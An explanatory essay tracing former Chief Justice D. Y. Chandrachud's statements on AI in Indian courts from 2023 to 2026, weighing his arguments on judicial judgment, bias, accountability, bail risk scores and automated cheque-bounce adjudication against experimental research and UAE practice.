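# D. Y. Chandrachud on why AI should not replace human judges

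## What Chandrachud has said about AI in court, 2023 to 2026

Dhananjaya Yeshwant Chandrachud was Chief Justice of India from November 2022 to November 2024. In speeches since 2023, both in office and in retirement, he has said that courts should use artificial intelligence (AI) for work such as translation, transcription, legal research and scheduling, but that deciding cases is a judge's job. Indian courts already use AI for some of that work. India is still writing the rules for its use, and the Supreme Court's AI Committee published draft regulations in June 2026.

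Adjudication means applying law to facts to settle the rights, duties or guilt of a party. In assistive use, AI does a task for the court, such as translating a judgment or finding precedents, and a human makes the decision. In automated adjudication, the system issues the decision, whether or not the parties have a right to go to a judge afterwards. Chandrachud has welcomed assistive use throughout. He has usually ruled out automated adjudication, though in December 2025 he suggested that some routine disputes might suit it.

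### The courts he helped to digitise

Chandrachud practised at the Bombay High Court and the Supreme Court and became Additional Solicitor General, a senior law officer of the central government, in 1998. He became a judge of the Bombay High Court in 2000, Chief Justice of the Allahabad High Court in 2013 and a judge of the Supreme Court in May 2016. These dates come from *Hon'ble Dr. Justice D.Y. Chandrachud*, his biography on the website of NALSA, India's legal aid authority. *D.Y. Chandrachud*, a profile in Supreme Court Observer, adds that he has a doctorate in law from Harvard and that his father was also Chief Justice of India.

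Chandrachud's interest in court technology comes partly from his work as an administrator. The Supreme Court of India's *Composition of e-Committee* (2020) lists him as chairperson of the committee that sets policy for eCourts, the government project to computerise Indian courts that began in 2007. A biography from the Jamnalal Bajaj Awards (2023) credits the committee under his leadership with video hearings, electronic filing and the digitising of records, in a system of more than 18,000 courts. It also describes the National Judicial Data Grid, a repository of decided and pending cases, as a step towards using AI in case management. An award biography is bound to be generous to its subject, but the change was clearly large. Chandrachud said in 2023 that Indian courts had held 43 million hearings by video, and LawStreet Journal reports that he later gave a figure of more than 2.9 million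 electronic case filings across 25 states.

His argument for technology starts from the backlog of court cases. In November 2026 he put it at more than 5.6 crore (56 million). Jagran's *एआई को सौंपें कोर्ट के 'नीरस' काम* (2026), a report in Hindi, traces the figure to the law minister, who told the upper house of Parliament in July 2026 that about 5.64 crore cases were pending. According to the same report, India has only 15 judges for every million people, and a district judge carries 2,200 cases on average. According to Jha's *Bail can't be based on probability scores*, another speaker at the event, Lalit Bhasin of the Society of Indian Law Firms, put the backlog above six crore. The minister's number is better to use because its origin is known.

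Chandrachud believes that courts lose most of their time to clerical work. If he is right, software could free much of judges' time without affecting their decisions. But with 15 judges per million people, India would probably have slow courts even if clerical work took no time.

The courts' current tools are mostly for that clerical work. The Press Information Bureau, the government's press office, gives the fullest official description in its explainer *From Digitisation to Intelligence* (2026). SUVAS (Supreme Court Vidhik Anuvaad Software, or "legal translation software") translates English judgments and orders into Indian languages. Judges write mainly in English, which many litigants do not read. The Supreme Court publishes judgments in 18 Indian languages on a free website, and committees of the Supreme Court and the High Courts oversee translation quality.

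Live transcription uses speech recognition trained on legal vocabulary and courtroom accents to turn oral argument into text in near real time, and people check the final version. The Supreme Court first tried it on 21 February 2023, during a Constitution Bench hearing, in which at least five judges sit on a major constitutional question. Chandrachud presided and told the lawyers that they would now have "a permanent record of the arguments", which law colleges could also study (The Hindu, 2023). In a written answer to India's Parliament, the government later said that almost ten main Constitution Bench matters had AI transcripts. The Supreme Court has since begun to extend the system to ordinary hearing days.

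Other tools are newer or less settled. The Supreme Court's registry and the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras have built software that flags defects in electronic filings, such as improper formatting, and a small group of advocates is testing it. LegRAA, the Legal Research Analysis Assistant, analyses documents for judges and pulls out the legal references. SUPACE, an experimental system not yet in regular use, looks for relevant precedents and helps judges understand the facts of a case. The Press Information Bureau describes all of this as assistive use but gives no error rates. LegRAA and SUPACE come closest to adjudication because judges reason from the precedents and facts in front of them.

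### The statements in order

Nearly all of the record of what Chandrachud said comes from newspapers, legal news sites and wire agencies. His best-documented speech in office was at a conference with Singapore's judges in April 2024, but the official papers confirm little beyond the date, place and programme. The Supreme Court of India's newsletter, the *Supreme Court Chronicle* (2024), prints a few of his sentences on the value of dialogue between judges but omits his remarks on AI. The Supreme Court of Singapore (2024) summarises only the keynote by its own Chief Justice, Sundaresh Menon, which Singapore Courts publish in full. The press is the only source for what Chandrachud said about AI in that speech, and some reports quote him while others paraphrase.

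Several Indian judges have said similar things about AI, so anyone relying on press reports can easily credit Chandrachud with their phrases. B. R. Gavai, then Chief Justice, called the value of discretion, empathy and judicial interpretation irreplaceable in a London lecture (The Pioneer, *Technology must complement, not replace, human mind in judicial decision-making*, 2025). Surya Kant, now Chief Justice, described the law as "shaped by empathy, moral reasoning" and an understanding of context (The Week, *Judiciary exploring AI-based tools but tech must augment not replace human mind*, 2025). Chandrachud's closest remark to either is a reference to "emotional intelligence" in August 2024.

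Chandrachud made his first substantial remarks on AI to graduating students at IIT Madras in Chennai on 22 July 2023, a date that The Tribune confirms. His theme was that no technology is neutral once people use it, and the remarks were not about judges. Sebastian (2023), in *CJI DY Chandrachud Cautions About Artificial Intelligence*, quotes him on recruitment software that favoured men because its makers had trained it on the profiles of successful employees, who were mostly male. He also mentioned that the Supreme Court was already trying out AI for transcription. That October the court signed an agreement with IIT Madras to work on transcription, translation, summaries and large language models for law (systems, like the one behind ChatGPT, that learn from a great mass of text and generate new text). The Supreme Court of India's *MOUs signed between Supreme Court and IIT Madras* (2023)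 describes the agreement as following from his visit.

Chandrachud discussed the use of AI in adjudication itself at the India-Singapore conference, which opened at the Supreme Court on 13 April 2024. He described two judges who had consulted ChatGPT. One, in Colombia, had asked it about an autistic child's exemption from therapy fees. The other, in the Punjab and Haryana High Court, wanted a broader picture of how courts approach bail. Chandrachud added that the Indian court had not used the answer in weighing the merits. Business Standard's *AI in modern processes raises complex ethical, legal considerations* quotes his conclusion from a Press Trust of India (PTI) dispatch: "we cannot avoid the question of using AI in court adjudication".

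This is the most open position in the record. He said that AI in adjudication offered opportunities as well as challenges, and he did not rule it out. Most of his warnings were about faults in the technology. Bawa (2024), in *Use Of AI In Court Adjudication Presents Both Opportunities & Challenges*, gives them at length, and they brought in much of the vocabulary of the debate:

- A hallucination is plausible but false output from an AI system, such as a judgment that does not exist.
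- A black box is a system whose route from input to output nobody can explain to the person it affects.
- Indirect discrimination occurs when a neutral-looking rule or system puts one group at a disadvantage.

Four months later he sounded much firmer. At a national conference on court technology in Chandigarh on 10 August 2024, he welcomed AI for tasks that machines can automate but said that it "can never supplant these uniquely human endeavors". Malik's *CJI Chandrachud stresses AI’s role in augmenting, not replacing human insight* quotes him describing these endeavors as "creative processes that are inherently human". He also said that AI could add to human inventiveness, "emotional intelligence and judgments" but could not take their place. Given the setting, his audience would have taken this to cover the judgments of courts. But his claim is a prediction about the limits of machines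 in general, and he did not say who should decide a case if the prediction turned out wrong.

The best-known episode from his time in office, though the least substantial, took place on 7 November 2024, three days before he left. While opening the National Judicial Museum and Archive at the Supreme Court, he asked its "AI lawyer", an animated advocate on a screen, whether the death penalty was constitutional in India. The Tribune's *CJI Chandrachud talks to ‘AI lawyer’; asks about death penalty* (2024) and NDTV's *How AI Responded To Chief Justice DY Chandrachud's Death Penalty Question* (2024) both report that it said yes, and added that the penalty was reserved for the rarest of rare cases. Stating this test, which the Supreme Court had already settled, is giving legal information, which is very different from deciding whether a particular defendant meets it.

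After he retired, Chandrachud linked the limits of AI more directly to courts. At a conference of the Welingkar Institute of Management in Mumbai on 27 February 2025, he mentioned a lawyer who faced sanctions for citing cases that AI had invented. He said this proved that "while machines can assist, they cannot replace human judgment". PTI's *AI can aid but not replace human judgment* is the original report, and The Economic Times carried the same text. He made much the same point in Pune, in a lecture in memory of the legal scholar S. P. Sathe. Urunkar's *AI Expands Scope of Legal Research* reports that lecture but only paraphrases him, so it is weak evidence for his exact wording.

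According to Bar and Bench's *AI-based resolution of cheque bounce cases is feasible*, Chandrachud suggested in December 2025 that AI might resolve cheque-bounce cases, which are criminal complaints over cheques that a bank has returned unpaid. His position therefore did not move steadily towards rejecting AI in court.

### The speech of 28 November 2026

Chandrachud's most developed statement came at the India Law AI Tech Summit in New Delhi on 28 November 2026. He praised AI for transcription, translation, listing cases and checking filings for defects. He said that "the best use of AI in a court is the boring one", according to the PTI report published in Business Standard as *AI can do boring work, decisions must belong to judges* (2026). In his view, trouble started when people asked AI for something more interesting. Even for the boring tasks, he said, a person had to check every citation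 and translation that a machine produced. According to Jagran's Hindi account of the speech, he described an unchecked translation as no more than a rumour about a judgment. He also said the court had to keep a record of each use of AI.

Chandrachud said of judicial decisions, "A human being decides and signs." Prokerala's *AI best suited for routine court work, not deciding cases* (2026), which carries a report from the news agency IANS, quotes him directly. PTI paraphrases the same point as a duty to decide and sign every judgment, so only the IANS report supports the exact wording.

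This claim differs in kind from the one he made in Chandigarh, where "can never supplant" was about what machines are able to do, and better machines could prove it wrong. "Decides and signs" assigns a responsibility, and a court could hold to it even if software reached the right answer more often than its judges did. In April 2024 he had treated the use of AI in adjudication as an open question, but by November 2026 he was telling courts where to stop using it.

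He also offered five tests for any AI tool in a courtroom. In Jha's report they are:

1. Human judges keep control of judicial decisions.
2. Courts do not use AI-based probability scores in matters of personal liberty, such as bail.
3. Courts tell litigants whenever they use AI in their cases.
4. The technology reaches people who have no digital access.
5. Secure systems and sovereign databases, meaning ones under India's own control, protect sensitive court data.

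The scores in the second test, usually called risk scores, are numbers or categories that estimate how likely a person is to reoffend or miss court. The draft regulations, which Chandrachud summarised in the same speech, would also keep AI out of risk assessment for bail.

"A tool that passes all five deserves a place in the courtroom," he said, and a tool that fails any of them does not. Taken literally, this standard is strict even for tools that only assist judges. Automated adjudication fails the first test, but a court that used an accurate translation program without telling the parties would fail the third. The fourth is harder to apply to a single tool, since whether a villager without a smartphone can reach a court depends on much more than the court's software. Neither Jha nor IANS puts the list in quotation marks, and their versions differ. IANS calls the items guiding principles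 and lists "protection of individual liberty" where Jha lists a ban on probability scores. Only the ban would settle whether a judge may look at a risk score before granting bail.

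## Why he says a human judge must decide

Chandrachud's reasons for keeping judges in charge do not all support the same rule. He has cited emotional intelligence, the dangers of bias and opacity, accountability and, in bail cases, personal liberty.

### Emotional intelligence and judgment

As Malik reports it, Chandrachud's August 2024 remark on "emotional intelligence" was not expressly about courts. If applied to courts, it could mean any of three things, each of which needs a separate answer: that a machine does not feel anything, that it misses what is particular about a case, or that a court owes the parties a hearing by another person.

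A machine's lack of feeling is a weak objection by itself. As Rachlinski (2015) points out in *Heart Versus Head*, judicial oaths require judges to put aside their feelings towards litigants. The public also expects them to succeed. If emotional intelligence helps a judge, it presumably does so by improving perception. For example, the judge may notice that a witness is frightened rather than evasive, or that a sensible rule is about to produce an absurd result. The more important objection is that a machine would miss such things, which researchers can at least partly test.

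The most relevant tests were first run on human judges. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) had judges decide a simulated appeal in a war crimes case. They varied whether the defendant came across as sympathetic or unsympathetic, which had no legal relevance, and which version of a weak precedent the judges saw. The rate at which judges upheld the lower court differed by 45 percent between the two defendants. The precedent had no detectable effect, though law professors had predicted it would matter more than the defendant.

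*Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (2024) compares 31 US federal judges with 91 students from elite American law schools on the same case. The students responded to precedent and not to sympathy, while the judges did the opposite. Only about eight judges decided each of the four versions of the case, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But *Judges in the Lab* (Spamann, 2021) describes a much larger experiment of this kind, with 299 judges from seven countries, including India. The effect of precedent was again barely detectable, and its estimated size was smaller than the effect of the defendant's irrelevant traits or of a sentence length that the researchers had planted in the file as an anchor.

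The precedents in that larger study were horizontal, meaning they came from a court at the same level. In India the Supreme Court's rulings bind every other court, and the experiment does not show that an Indian trial judge would ignore one.

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, then gave the war crimes appeal to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model. They kept the two-by-two design so that they could compare its decisions with those of the 31 federal judges. GPT-4o behaved like the students, in that precedent affected its decisions strongly and sympathy did not. The researchers tried to make it act more like a judge, for instance by asking it to predict how a panel would rule or telling it to consider sympathy. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (Posner and Saran, 2025), a summary written by the model Claude and edited by the researchers, adds that GPT-4o would acknowledge the sympathetic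 facts and then dismiss them as legally irrelevant.

Whether this counts for or against the machine depends on what a judge is for. It counts in the machine's favor for anyone who wants courts to treat like cases alike, because an unpopular defendant has more to fear from a judge who responds to character than from one who follows precedent. *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* calls the sympathy effect bias. Posner and Saran argue instead that "the apparent weakness of human judges is actually a strength", a view quoted by Norton and Rapoport, a US bankruptcy judge and a law professor, in the ABI Journal in August 2025. People can depart from a rule when following it would produce a bad outcome. Posner and Saran also argue that, unless students are better judges than professionals, GPT-4o must be the worse judge because it decides like a student.

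That last argument is weaker than it seems, because the experiment shows that GPT-4o lacks a habit experienced judges have but doesn't show whether the habit is wise. In this case it probably was not, since the researchers had picked traits with no bearing on the law. Mercy has a recognised place in sentencing, but it is harder to defend as a reason for one appeal to succeed and an identical one to fail. Norton describes a stricter practice in her own court. If the law and evidence compel a decision that will make a bad precedent, she says, "I will hold my nose and do it."

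In Posner and Saran's follow-up, *Silicon Formalism*, participants decided which US state's law governed a claim over a car accident, applying either a fixed rule or a more flexible standard. Posner presented the result in a lecture in April 2026. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, human judges reached inconsistent outcomes and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong, while the AI models made no mistakes. The models were GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, so strict legalism was not unique to GPT-4o. However, the researchers counted any departure from the law as an error. Under the flexible standard, some of those departures may have been judges using the discretion the law gave them.

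The best experimental support for Chandrachud comes from Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*. They compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments covering about 50,000 decisions. The human participants balanced the legal rule against the justice of the particular case, but the models did not. When told to follow the law, the models largely ignored justice, and when told to decide by justice, they disregarded the rules. So they could respond to the particulars of a case, but they treated law and justice as alternatives. Asking them to consider sympathy made them somewhat less rigid, though still far more rigid than people. Chandrachud said "never" in Chandigarh, which goes well beyond this evidence, because the study tested models from 2024 and 2025 and does not rule out a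 later one that strikes a balance.

The claim that a court owes people a human hearing differs from the others because it would hold even if a machine reached better results. Part of the case for it is practical. Norton says she has often expected to rule one way and then ruled the other after hearing the evidence and arguments, and she recalls that new judges learn how to make parties feel heard. But a program can also change its output when someone adds an argument, so the claim has to rest on the idea that respect requires letting a person who may lose their home or freedom put their case to someone who understands what that loss means. Experiments on accuracy can neither refute nor establish this, and many litigants might prefer a quick, correct answer from a machine to a hearing years away.

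### Bias and opacity

In more technical remarks in April 2024, Chandrachud said that indirect discrimination could enter an AI system at two stages, according to both Bawa and Business Standard. During training, incomplete or inaccurate data can produce biased results. For example, if police have searched one neighbourhood more heavily than another, a system that learns from arrest records will rate people who live there as more dangerous, even if they offend no more often. During processing, an opaque algorithm can treat people unequally in ways its own developers cannot explain. His example was again hiring software.

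The two stages differ in that bad data causes bias, whereas opacity mainly stops people from finding and correcting it. A transparent system can be just as unfair, but the person who loses can at least see what to challenge.

His legal example was *D.H. and Others v. the Czech Republic*, which the European Court of Human Rights decided in 2007. Czech schools had used intelligence tests to decide which children should go to special schools. The tests were the same for everyone, but they did not allow for the language and culture of Roma children, and a disproportionate number of them ended up in the special schools. The court found discrimination without requiring proof of intent.

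The case illustrates indirect discrimination well, but it is awkward for the argument that humans must decide. People chose the tests, gave them and acted on the scores, with no algorithm involved. The families won largely because of statistics, which revealed a pattern that no single child's file would have shown.

Human bias can be just as hard to see in a courtroom. In Spamann and Klöhn's experiment, the judges' written reasons discussed precedent, other legal points and policy, but never mentioned the defendant's traits. An appeal court reading any one of those judgments would have found nothing wrong with it. The bias showed up only because other judges had received the same case with a different defendant.

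Auditors can test software this way on a scale that no court could arrange with people. A human judge who saw the same file even twice, with only the defendant's race changed, would realise it was a test. *LLMs as Simulated Jurors* describes one such audit, using sexual assault cases. The researchers varied the defendant's race and social status, the number of allegations and the delay in reporting, in 24 combinations, and collected 2,304 responses from language models.

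Chandrachud accepts some of this, since in the same speech he called for "robust auditing mechanisms" against hallucinations. But an audit catches only what the auditors think to vary. One designed around race in America would reveal little about how a model treats caste or religion in India, or the names and addresses that signal them. Suppliers also update their models, so an audit of last year's version may not hold for this year's. Katz and Zamir found far less variation in the models' decisions than in people's. That consistency is usually welcome, but if every court used one system with a hidden prejudice, every litigant in the affected group would face it, whereas human judges differ in their prejudices.

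These are strong reasons to refuse an untested or secret system, but they do not show that a human must always decide. A court that relied on them alone would have to drop its objection once a system did better than the court's judges on tests of fairness.

### Accountability and legitimacy

By November 2026 Chandrachud had an argument that would apply even if the machine had no faults. "The decision and the reasons for it must belong to the judge," he said, according to the Prokerala report. He added that a language model cannot be held to account through appeals and does not carry a judge's constitutional responsibility.

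If Chandrachud meant that nobody could review a machine's decision, he was wrong. An appeal court does not normally ask the lower-court judge questions. It reads the judgment and the record, looks for errors of law or fact, and upholds the result or sets it aside. It could do the same with a judgment written by software.

A deeper objection is that a machine would not have real reasons for its decisions. In *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, Afrouzi argues that a valid judgment must rest on the right kind of rationale, and that even an AI system that accurately predicted a good judge's decisions would rely instead on correlations, such as patterns of syntax in legal texts. Posner similarly argues that the plausible legal arguments today's models produce may not be what drove their decisions.

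But the judges in the war crimes experiment also gave legal reasons that left out what had apparently influenced them. Posner calls this gap between how courts justify decisions and how judges reach them the "paradox of the official story", and he notes that AI learns from the official story. If judgments need perfectly candid reasons, many human judgments fail too. Afrouzi could answer that a judge can at least decide for the stated reason, whereas a system built on correlations never can. That is a serious reply, but it depends on a disputed view of what language models do, so courts would be unwise to base a constitutional rule on it.

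The argument is stronger as a claim about who holds judicial office. The Indian constitution gives judicial power to particular people, who are appointed by a set procedure, swear an oath and can be removed for proved misbehaviour. A judge who jails someone uses that power in their own name. If software makes the decision, the power passes to something that nobody appointed and nobody can remove for misconduct. The supplier and the officials who bought the software can answer for the purchase, but they did not hear the case.

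This accountability is limited. Judges do not lose their posts for honest mistakes, and litigants generally cannot sue them over a bad ruling, because judges who feared such consequences would not be independent. But a known person still has to give public reasons, accept reversal and face colleagues, lawyers and the press. This matters most where the law does not settle the answer. The University of Chicago Law School quotes Posner as saying of such close cases, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it." Where the law gives one clear answer, it matters less who supplies it, provided that someone with authority can correct a mistake.

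Parliament could make a judge formally responsible for whatever a machine decides, but that would not satisfy Chandrachud's argument, because he wants the reasons as well as the signature to be the judge's. His wording leaves more room for "simulated judgments", the term *AI-Judicial Simulation* (Akdemir, Lim and colleagues, 2026) uses when a language model contributes to the written opinion while the judge keeps ultimate control and responsibility. A judge can make the reasons in someone else's draft their own, but only by thinking the case through well enough that they could have rejected the draft.

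### Liberty and probability scores

Chandrachud goes further on bail, where his ban on probability scores, as Jha reports it, would rule out even a score that the judge was free to ignore. The arguments that a human must decide cannot by themselves justify this, because a judge who reads a score and then makes up their own mind is still deciding.

Developers build a bail risk score from records of people released before trial, which show who missed a hearing or was arrested again. They look for facts associated with those outcomes, such as age, pending charges and earlier missed hearings, and give each one a weight. The program adds up the weights for a new defendant and converts the total into a percentage or a category such as "high risk". The Public Safety Assessment, which many American courts use, does this with nine facts about a person's age and criminal history. Machine-learning systems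 can use many more facts and combine them in ways that are harder to explain.

A score of 20 percent means that about 20 in every 100 people with similar records missed court or were arrested again. It does not identify which 20. Refusing bail because of this score means jailing some people who would have come back to court, because of what others like them did. This is probably Chandrachud's main objection, and it is especially strong before trial, when the law still presumes the accused innocent.

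But judges do the same thing. A judge who refuses bail because the accused might flee is making a prediction, and can base it only on experience of other people. Judges don't attach a probability to these predictions, so nobody can check how often they are right.

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), is the best-known attempt to compare judges with algorithms. It used bail cases from New York City and counted missed court dates as crime. In its simulation, an algorithm could have cut crime by up to 24.7 percent while jailing the same share of defendants, or cut the jailing rate by up to 41.9 percent with no rise in crime.

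Those figures depend on outcomes that nobody observed. If a judge kept someone in jail, the data cannot show what that person would have done outside, and the judge may have seen something in court that was not in the file. To address this, Kleinberg and colleagues relied mainly on the fact that New York assigned cases to judges almost at random, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. They started with the people whom lenient judges had released, let the algorithm choose which of them to jail until it matched a stricter judge's rate, and compared the results. The method is fairly convincing, but it is still a simulation. They also assessed bail decisions mainly by whether they prevented crime or missed hearings, while a judge may have other proper concerns, such as a defendant's illness or dependent children.

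More recent evidence from a real court is less favourable to risk scores. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?*, analysed a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which the judge saw the Public Safety Assessment in some cases and not in others. Seeing it did not make decisions on cash bail more accurate. The researchers also estimated that replacing the judge with either the score or a large language model would have led to worse decisions. The trial covered only one county, and a better algorithm might have done better, but it weakens the claim that courts lose a great deal by doing without scores.

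None of this was Indian data, and a score trained on Indian records would reproduce the habits of Indian police and courts, including who could afford a lawyer and who got bail. That supports a ban for now, but not a permanent ban on every kind of score. According to Sahdev's *Supreme Court AI rules* (2026), India's draft regulations bar AI from determining bail eligibility and prohibit "black-box" risk scoring. Chandrachud's test would also exclude an AI score with fully public weights. To justify that, he needs the principle that courts should not jail people on statistics about others, but a judge's unspoken hunch about flight risk violates the same principle.

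## Whether AI could decide some cases by itself

Chandrachud suggested an exception to human judges deciding cases on 6 December 2025, at an International Bar Association (IBA) symposium on litigation in India. The IBA (2025) programme lists him as keynote speaker for a session on the benefits and risks of AI in settling disputes. Someone said to him that places such as the United Arab Emirates had moved traffic offences, small claims and bounced cheques entirely to AI. According to Bar and Bench, he answered that India could contemplate automated handling of disputes whose outcomes "do not have a very significant impact on basic or fundamental human rights". He gave cheque-bounce cases as an example because they are among the largest groups of pending cases and can be handled in a standard way.

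He suggested that in motor accident claims, AI could offer the victim an instant award. The insurer would have to accept it, but the victim could ask a judge to decide instead. Housing and rent cases would stay under human supervision, because a wrong decision could cause a vulnerable tenant to lose their home.

The one-sided accident scheme makes some sense. An insurer handles thousands of claims, so awards that are too high or too low will roughly even out, provided the system isn't biased overall. A victim usually has only one claim, so nothing offsets an award that is too low. The scheme's weakness is that it relies on the victim's choice, and someone who can't work and faces years of litigation may well accept much less than a court would give.

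He allowed this much because he thought efficiency "must itself also be a constitutional value". He thought India's eagerness to give litigants the widest procedural rights had made its courts virtually dysfunctional. He argued that India therefore had to "allow for some degree of injustice within the system", since a system that tried to correct every error would stop working.

Courts already accept some error for the sake of finality, as when appeal deadlines leave some wrong judgments standing. A trader who waits five years for money she is owed also suffers an injustice, even if the eventual judgment is right. But this argument does not settle who should bear the mistakes. If an automated system decided a million cases and got two percent wrong, it would wrong 20,000 people, probably including many of those least able to complain. Those errors are much easier to accept if each of these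 people can have a judge review the decision.

### One cheque-bounce case, step by step

Section 138 of the Negotiable Instruments Act makes it an offence to pay a debt with a cheque that the bank returns for lack of funds, if the person who wrote it then ignores a written demand for the money. Suppose Ravi, a shopkeeper, buys goods worth ₹200,000 from Asha, a wholesaler, in January 2026. He gives her a cheque for the full amount, dated 2 March, and she deposits it a few days later.

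| Date | Step | What it takes to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| 11 March | Asha's bank tells her that the cheque has come back for lack of funds. | Mechanical: the bank's memo gives the reason. |
| 20 March | Asha sends Ravi a written demand for ₹200,000. She has 30 days from the bank's message, until 10 April. | Mechanical, unless the wording is unclear. |
| 24 March | Ravi receives the demand and has 15 days to pay, until 8 April. | Mechanical if he admits receiving it. Otherwise a court must weigh evidence of delivery. |
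| 27 April | Asha files a complaint with a magistrate. She has one month from 9 April, until 9 May. | Mechanical if she is on time. A late complaint needs a good excuse, which a judge assesses. |
| Trial | The law presumes that Ravi gave the cheque to pay a debt. | Nearly mechanical once he admits his signature. |
| Trial | Ravi tries to rebut the presumption. | Judgment. |
| After a conviction | The court chooses a sentence. | Judgment. |

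Ravi admits that he signed the cheque. He says he paid Asha ₹50,000 in cash on 10 February, so he owed only ₹150,000 when she deposited the cheque. Asha agrees that she received the cash but says it paid off an older bill. If Ravi is right, the court should acquit him. Chandrachud wrote the Supreme Court judgment on this point, *Dashrathbhai Trikambhai Patel v. Hitesh Mahendrabhai Patel* (2022). The Court held that section 138 does not apply when someone has paid part of the debt and the creditor presents the cheque for the whole sum without recording the part-payment on it.

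Ravi only has to show that his account is more likely than not, which he can do by exposing gaps in Asha's evidence. A magistrate might ask whether the older bill exists, why Asha gave no receipt and how the two usually did business. A language model could compare their ledgers and messages, perhaps more thoroughly than a busy magistrate would. But the outcome depends on somebody demanding the missing ledger and deciding whom to believe.

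Many cases never reach this stage. If the accused has no defence, the dates and the presumption settle nearly everything, and software could draft the order in seconds. But the presumption also makes automation dangerous, because a system could treat silence as guilt. It could not distinguish a shopkeeper who cannot read the demand, or never sees the message on his phone, from one who has no defence.

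Faster decisions might also reduce the backlog less than Chandrachud hoped. In *Makwana Mangaldas Tulsidas v. State of Gujarat* (2020), the Supreme Court put pending cheque-bounce cases at more than 35 lakh (3.5 million), over 15 percent of criminal cases in the district courts. It named the difficulty of getting the accused to court as a major cause of the backlog, and using AI to decide cases faster would not remove that difficulty.

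The penalty is the biggest problem for Chandrachud's premise. A court can jail someone for up to two years under section 138, or up to one year after a summary trial, the quicker procedure designed for these cases. It can also impose a fine of up to twice the value of the cheque, or ₹400,000 in Ravi's case. Few outcomes affect basic rights more than prison. In *Judicial Responsibility in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a speech at Chandrachud's conference, Menon (2024) saw a "compelling argument" for keeping criminal adjudication under human control, because criminal law expresses the values a society wants to defend.

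Chandrachud could answer that these cases are criminal mainly in form. In 2021 the Supreme Court called the proceeding a "civil sheep" in a "criminal wolf's" clothing, since its main purpose is to get the creditor paid. That answer helps him only if the automated version leaves out the criminal penalties. Parliament could limit a machine to ordering payment and leave convictions and prison sentences to a magistrate. His premise would then be roughly true, although an order for ₹200,000 could still put a small shop out of business.

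### What Delhi and the UAE have automated

Chandrachud cited Delhi's virtual courts as his Indian precedent, saying they had taken over routine traffic cases that once occupied dozens of magistrates. These courts automate very little adjudication. A driver who gets a ticket can admit the offence and pay the fine online, or contest it, which sends the case to an ordinary court. The time saved comes from drivers who do not dispute the charge. A similar system would suit a cheque-bounce case in which the debtor admits the debt and can pay, but it could not be used to determine whether Ravi's ₹50,000 went towards this bill or an older one.

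The UAE example put to him is weaker than it sounded. Gulf News' *Penal order enables speedy disposal of bounced cheque cases in Dubai* explains that a scheme begun in December 2017 let Dubai prosecutors fine people for bounced cheques worth less than Dh200,000 without going to court. The fine was Dh2,000 for cheques up to Dh50,000, Dh5,000 for those up to Dh100,000 and Dh10,000 for larger ones, so a clerk could have worked it out from a printed table. The National's *More than 13,000 bounced cheque cases settled out of court last year* reports that cheques made up 13,517 of the 16,289 cases that prosecutors settled this way in 2020.

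AI had a small part in this. When prosecutors moved the service to mobile phones, they used AI and face recognition to confirm the suspect's identity, according to an official quoted by Arabian Business. A person could object to the fine online. Paying it settled only the criminal side, and the creditor could still sue for the debt, according to Gulf News' *Dubai*, a report on the phone service. The courts therefore still handled the part of the dispute that needed the most judgment.

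The Central Bank of the UAE then announced in *The Central Bank, the Ministry of Economy and the Ministry of Justice* (2021) that the country would decriminalise cheques without funds from 2 January 2022. Creditors could go directly to a judge for an order to pay, and banks had to pay out whatever money the account held, according to The National's *Dubai courts begin decriminalising cases of bounced cheques* (2021). Dubai thus took thousands of cheque cases out of its criminal courts with a list of fines and a change in the law. India could try both measures without having AI decide any cases.

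Newer Emirati systems come closer to deciding cases. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *United Arab Emirates* (2026), a survey of AI in criminal justice, found that judges' reported use of AI was limited as of March 2026, and was mainly for managing cases and preparing draft judgments. In Abu Dhabi, a program copies the names of the accused and the charges into the draft. Rasheed's *No papers, no documents, no lawyers* (2025) describes a government simulation of a future court in which AI proposes a whole judgment that the judge can edit or replace.

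On 28 July 2026 the UAE launched an AI platform that gives judges recommendations as well as research. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, the country has stressed that the platform is not meant to replace judges. Middle East AI News' *Abu Dhabi to launch world’s first AI Judicial Platform* describes what appears to be the same system, with a first phase due in September and "full human supervision". These accounts do not support the claim that the UAE had handed cheque cases entirely to AI.

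### How far others would go

Surya Kant, the current Chief Justice, would not go as far as Chandrachud did in 2025. In his best-known remark on the subject, from a March 2026 speech in Bengaluru reported in LiveLaw's *AI Doesn't Have Qualities Of A Judge* (2026), he finds it hard to imagine a "pre-programmed machine" making the final decision on someone's life or liberty. Because the remark is limited to life and liberty, it might not cover an order to pay ₹200,000.

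In Moscow three months later, he said that AI "cannot determine outcomes, assess witness credibility, evaluate evidence or exercise judicial discretion", according to The Pioneer's *Justice must remain a human endeavour* (2026). This time he made no exception for small or routine cases. The New Indian Express's *AI can augment reasoning but cannot substitute judicial conscience* (2026) reports that he said much the same in August. He does welcome AI in mediation, where software can suggest settlement terms based on past outcomes. This is consistent with his position because the parties can refuse the suggested terms.

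A flat ban is easy to apply because nobody has to argue about which cases are routine. But it can leave people such as Asha waiting years for a magistrate to confirm what the bank's memo already shows.

Sir Geoffrey Vos, who as Master of the Rolls heads civil justice in England and Wales, would let parties choose to have a machine decide their case. In *The implications of the development of artificial intelligence on the judiciary*, the John Lehane Memorial Lecture given in Sydney on 18 August, Vos (2026) argues that courts should not impose a machine's decision on anyone who has not given free and fully informed consent. He notes that people already accept some automated decisions. By his figures, eBay decides 60 million disputes a year, 90 percent of them with no human involvement. He also expects litigants to trust machines more once the machines prove at least as reliable as judges.

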